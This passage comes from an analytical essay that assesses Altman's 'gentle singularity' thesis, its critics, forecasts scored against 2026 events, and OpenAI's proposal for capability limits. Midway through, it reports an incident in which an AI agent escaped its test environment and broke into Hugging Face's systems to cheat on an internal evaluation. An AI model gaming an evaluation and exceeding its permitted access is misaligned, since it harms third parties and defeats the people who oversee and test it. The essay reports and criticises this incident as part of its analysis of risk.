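He also thought the two steps contradicted each other, because he didn't see how each user could have a lot of freedom if every AI system acted towards what "we collectively really want". For example, if a user asks for a thousand different letters opposing a housing project that most of the neighbours support, an AI aligned with the user would write them, but one aligned with the neighbourhood might refuse.

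Altman's partial answer was that society should set broad bounds and users should choose freely within them. That removes the logical contradiction, but all the difficult cases then depend on the bounds, which Altman left for others to propose. Mowshowitz accused him of passing the questions to society and then telling everyone else to go first as soon as he might have had to join the discussion.

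Wide access raises another problem even if every system is aligned with its user. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his response to the company's March document, Mowshowitz argued that competition would push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI. Once people no longer contribute anything to a decision, a firm that still involves them will lose to one that does not. Each handover makes sense for whoever makes it, but together they leave people with little control. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It can happen without malice, malfunction or any sudden event, so a smooth transition does not protect against it.

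Two safety advocates whom Mowshowitz quoted disagreed about whether Altman had described alignment correctly. Altman's example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which serves users' short-term preferences. Eli Lifland was more worried that nobody would be able to align superintelligence with any goal. Lifland is a professional forecaster and co-author of AI 2027, a scenario in which, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, AI could replace most economically productive human work within two years. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety group Palisade Research, thought Altman had the right target, because aligning AI with a long-term goal is one case of aligning it with any goal. But he thought Altman was "wildly optimistic" about achieving it.

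Lifland rightly answered that the feed example still gave the wrong impression. Engineers know how to build a feed that serves users better, but companies choose to pursue other goals. Lifland feared that developers would be unable to make AI systems pursue the goals they chose, whatever those were.

The economic commentator Matt Yglesias wanted Altman to say which new policy ideas a much richer world should consider. Mowshowitz thought an honest Altman would answer that the world isn't rich enough yet, and that anyone who names painful trade-offs before they are unavoidable only invites attack. He found this a fairly convincing reason for silence. But he doubted that people could enforce a social contract on superintelligent systems or their owners. He thought the rich might well treat everyone else generously, but that nothing would force them to.

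Altman closed by hoping that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". The podcaster Rob Wiblin found this puzzling, and so did Mowshowitz, who read it as a request not to regulate OpenAI. Daniel Faggella, who had attributed the word "gentle" to Altman's incentives, expected "a million things at once" and thought that almost nothing of human values would survive. He gave no argument for this, so his view shows little more than how far opinions differed.

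### One smooth curve

Altman's argument from the curve is easier to test with numbers. Suppose AI capability doubles every year, and institutions such as courts, regulators and schools are always ready for the AI of two years ago.

| Year | AI capability | What institutions can handle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 24 |

Institutions are always ready for a quarter of the frontier's capability, so no year feels like a break from the last. But the absolute gap doubles every year. If the harm from a failure depends on how capable the system is, a steady ratio does not limit that harm. And if mistakes become irreversible at some level of capability, institutions will be ready for that level two years too late, even if capability rose smoothly.

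The ratio stays constant only while the doubling time does. With a lag of *L* years and a doubling time of *T* years, institutions are at 2^(−*L*/*T*) of the frontier. If capability doubled every ten years, a two-year lag would leave them at 87%. The same lag would leave them at 1/16 if it doubled every six months, and at 1/256 if it doubled every three. Altman hopes to do a decade's research in a year, or a month, which would mean shorter doubling times. In February 2026 he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *Altman warns the world is not prepared*.

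Even a perfectly smooth curve can rise without limit in a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years. In theory, capability would pass every level by then without a single jump. Physical limits would intervene, but the smooth start would have given people no warning of how abruptly capability would later rise.

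A gradualist could reply that AI will also help institutions respond faster. If their lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time, the ratio between the two stays the same. But the historical argument counts against this, since the slow organisations and laws that delay AI's economic effects must also respond to its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, so slow deployment delays both. This answer works for lost jobs and bad medical advice, but much less well for a system that escapes its developer's control before release.

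Smooth gains in ability can also have sudden effects. In his reply to OpenAI, Mowshowitz argued that removing the last person from a process is a much bigger step than removing the others. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a job a hundred times faster than a person, who still does the rest. The whole job gets only about nine times faster, until AI can also do the last tenth at that speed and the job gets a hundred times faster. Mowshowitz expected similar thresholds in safety, where precautions that worked on one model would fail on the next, probably just as failures became more dangerous.

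He nevertheless supported releasing models step by step for now, as long as developers also used the experience to work out when to stop. He defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 on the same grounds, because the company was testing whether the model was harmless while it could still withdraw the model. He also noted a drawback that the case for early release omits. ChatGPT's launch set off a rush of interest and spending across the industry, so a release meant to give society time to adapt may also have reduced that time. By late 2025, OpenAI itself was asking whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

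### Smooth, slow and safe

"Gentle" covers three separate claims: that AI's abilities grow without jumps, that society has years to adjust, and that people stay alive and in control. Altman defended the first, and he defended the third on the condition that someone solves alignment. His dates are hard to reconcile with society having years to adjust, which is the only claim Pethokoukis defended. Mowshowitz disputed all three, but most of his case against safety would still hold if AI's abilities grew smoothly, because people can lose a competition gradually.

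Narayanan and Kapoor defended slow change and argued separately for safety. They argue that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this is not particularly hard, because many of the limits on an AI system are external, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They note that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject this one. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which Altman believed had already begun in larval form.

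## How the arguments fared from August 2025 to December 2026

### GPT-5 and the criticism of April 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two months after "The Gentle Singularity", and gave its critics their best example of hype so far. Altman compared using the model to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject, but users soon posted examples of its basic mistakes. Many also complained that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o overnight, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He granted that it was a moderate improvement but said it failed in the same ways as earlier models, for example by breaking the rules of chess.

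Marcus was right that GPT-5 fell short of its promotion, but the launch is much weaker evidence that progress had stalled. METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. The figure was about an hour and a half for o3, which was four months older, and about five minutes for the original GPT-4. GPT-5 seemed a small step partly because OpenAI, following its policy of early release, had already released several models stronger than GPT-4. Having done so, it couldn't honestly advertise GPT-5 as a leap.

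A week after the launch, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had botched parts of it and that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. OpenAI needs investors' money, so he had little reason to say that, and it counts slightly against the view that he only said what suited investors.

In April 2026 Ars Technica criticised the June essay as a pitch, much as other commentators had in 2025. That month OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a set of policy ideas for the arrival of superintelligence. Critics called it cover for "regulatory nihilism", suspecting that OpenAI was discussing grand reforms to look responsible while it avoided binding rules. Their charge is easier to test than one of insincerity, because OpenAI could answer it by backing specific rules that would constrain it.

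Altman's own worries in 2026 were mostly about power. In *Our principles* (2026), he predicted that what people could do with AI would far exceed what they could do with steam engines or electricity, but added that widespread flourishing was "not guaranteed". In August he told the podcaster David Senra that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

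### Scoring the forecasts

By December 2026, two of the dated forecasts in "The Gentle Singularity" had come due, and both were right.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2025: agents that do real cognitive work, above all writing code | Correct |
| 2026: systems that can work out novel insights | Correct |
| 2026: "very small discoveries" (OpenAI's later, more modest version) | Too cautious |
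| 2027: robots that do tasks in the real world | Not yet due |
| 2030 and after: far more productive people, abundant intelligence and energy | Not yet due |

Altman deserves little credit for the 2025 forecast, since he wrote in the middle of that year that the agents had already arrived.

Altman's forecast for 2026 was riskier. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved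 the three-dimensional case only the year before.

"Novel insights" is a vague phrase. On a lenient reading, the forecast had already come true when Altman made it, because a month earlier Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to multiply certain matrices. The 2026 results also satisfy a strict reading, because mathematicians had wanted those answers for decades.

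This refutes the charge that Altman "massively overstated" what AI would do in the near future, at least for the predictions whose dates have passed. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 in fact understated AI's progress. Altman said in December that, at the start of the year, hardly any experts in AI or mathematics had expected what models could do by the end of it.

Some of the critics' objections still stand. The most striking results came in mathematics, one of the two fields where Marcus had expected the newer methods to help most. Altman admitted in the same December interview that he had no strong intuition about how much progress would slow when AI has to wait for data from the physical world. His forecasts about robots and cures depend on how large that slowdown is. The success of two near-term forecasts is also weak evidence that superintelligence will be safe or that its benefits will reach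 everyone.

### Has it been gentle?

The economic figures suggest fairly gentle change. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, and would double output per hour in about 33 years. Gradualists such as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a figure like this even in a year when AI made great advances in mathematics.

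Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Altman had warned in February 2025 that the balance between capital and labour could get messed up. But the share had been falling, with interruptions, for decades before ChatGPT, and the figure alone does not show how much of the latest fall is due to AI.

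Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Press coverage linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but the enrolment data, collected by the National Student Clearinghouse, don't include students' reasons. Even if AI is the cause, the drop mostly reflects the job market students expect when they graduate.

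Most people's working lives had not changed abruptly by the end of 2026, but as Mowshowitz had pointed out, both camps expected calm before superintelligence. Productivity statistics also can't show whether developers are losing control of a system.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to try to cheat on an internal evaluation. Days later Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." Coming so soon after the break-in, his remarks drew headlines such as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Altman still expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive".

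In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the claim to Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson thought that in a singularity, people would lose control of an AI system, and the system would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The second part "didn't happen at all", he said. The models were pursuing a task people had given them, though in a way nobody had anticipated, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

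Jackson's objection is a good argument against using the word "singularity", but it gives little reason to worry less about safety. An agent that attacks another company because it was told to do well on a test causes harm without having any goals of its own. Early release is supposed to reveal such failures while they are small, and OpenAI could learn from this one, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the experiment.

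Altman also used the word "singularity" too loosely for anyone to check a forecast against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez observed that if the singularity begins while people are in control and daily life looks normal, then any new ability can count as another sign of it. In June 2025 Altman wrote that we were past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said we were in the singularity, but by December he had moved back to saying we were "on the eve" of it.

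Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, replied that AI does not improve itself. If they are right, the self-improvement loop central to "The Gentle Singularity" does not exist.

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

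If all research consisted of such tasks and checking the agents' work took no time, people would do only the remaining 54% and finish 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. Real gains from this source would be smaller, because checking takes time and much research consists of longer tasks. But researchers also get help with tasks that agents can't finish alone.

Riemer and Peter are therefore right about the full self-improvement loop. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, which implies that they could not yet do so. But AI was already doing a good part of the work of building better AI, and by one measure its share had doubled in seven months. This is close to what Altman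 meant by a "larval version" of self-improvement.

### The call for limits

In the same post, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Other people in the industry doubted the companies could do so alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

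On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed two principles:

- Limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
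- Proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer passes each new threshold of capability.

They wanted shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

They suggested perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ", as a measure alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction error, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which a model is choosing. GPT-4's error of about 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5, and the recent model's 0.76 to 2.1. Better predictors have lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity.

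This limit would have gaps on its own. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from reasoning, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. A minimum set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2. The limit would also miss gains from running many copies of a model together.

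Critics focused on what the proposal left out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their only guidance was that a developer should pass the first limit only if it could still monitor its models' behaviour. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

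Downes overstated the point. A rule that requires proof of safeguards could stop a company that has none, although someone has to judge the proof. Altman wrote on X that limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases", and a developer in a hurry may become confident sooner than anyone else.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought the story belonged in *The Onion* because Altman is someone who could do something about it. Altman answers that a company that stops alone gives its rivals the lead. That is a fair reply to a demand that OpenAI stop unconditionally, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not name a level at which it would stop if the others did.

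### The December interview

Altman went further on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, released on 6 December. He called himself a natural-born "tech accelerationist" but said he had regretfully concluded that AI needed a cap. He said his confidence that companies could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

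In an edited Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman also says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately, and that people in 2020 could roughly see 2025, but that he could not confidently predict 2029. This gives the forecasters of 2000 too much credit. It also fits poorly with the June essay's description of progress as a single smooth curve. If AI's abilities doubled at a constant rate, looking three years ahead should be about as hard in 2026 as it was in 2020.

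Altman had an immediate example in cryptography. Days before the interview came out, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic. US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption, and eight technology companies brought their deadlines forward to the first half of 2027, according to a second transcript, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026). Ben Horowitz, who co-founded a16z and co-hosted the interview, said that replacing encryption is manageable given time, but that the results would be bad if the old system broke before the new one was ready. Altman said the underlying problem was that machines develop on machine time while people still live on human time, a mismatch that had already worried critics of the gentle thesis.

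Altman's historical comparison also changed. In June 2025 he used the industrial revolution to reassure people about jobs. He now hoped AI would feel more like the Renaissance, because factory shifts and mindless work had made life feel less human for many people even as they grew richer.

### The 2025 plan beside the 2026 limits

| | June 2025 | November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Solve it first, with a robust guarantee | Necessary, but perhaps not enough for control |
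| Capability | Scale smoothly through superintelligence | Keep it within a limit relative to people |
| Moving to the next stage | No test specified | Show sufficient safeguards at each threshold |
| Access | Cheap and widely available | Several leading companies, with broad access to models and computing power |
| Nobody should hold too much power | No person, company or country | No person, company or model |
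| Bounds | Society sets broad bounds for users | Companies share limits on the systems themselves, and society decides how far AI should exceed people |

The largest change is in the first row. Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Taken literally, the argument is odd, since a perfectly aligned system would presumably let people correct it if they wanted to. It makes more sense as a point about checking, because people can't verify that a system is aligned if they can't follow what it is doing. That would explain why the first threshold depends on monitoring. Either way, Altman had taken up the danger of losing control, which neither 2025 essay discussed.

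Altman's aims for access and power changed much less. In mid-2026 OpenAI still described the safer future as one in which power is "broadly distributed". But it had added "model" to the list of things that should not hold too much power, treating AI itself as a possible rival to people.

### Who would set the limit

News reports of the interview differ on who would impose the cap. Sanders wrote that Altman wanted governments to do it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, wrote that Altman wanted AI companies to agree on it.

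Stanciuc's version fits Altman's words better. In both Chinese transcripts, Altman says that "society" may want a cap, and he gives governments the leading role only when he discusses cryptography. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that "we are going to need common limits" on self-improvement, but Sanders' version of the sentence lacks the word "common". According to 凤凰网, Altman also said that OpenAI was already discussing a perplexity cap with other companies and was fairly optimistic that they would agree.

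As Faisal noted, the November proposal does not mention government involvement, although Dario Amodei had published detailed ideas for legislation hours earlier. It therefore does little to answer the critics who complained of regulatory nihilism in April. Altman had been more willing to involve governments in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI.

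In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the public to decide the limits of powerful AI systems democratically, The Decoder reported. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. They also proposed an international enforcement body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the strongest systems and require audits. The 2026 proposal includes no such body, although OpenAI was by then much closer to building the systems that body was meant to inspect.
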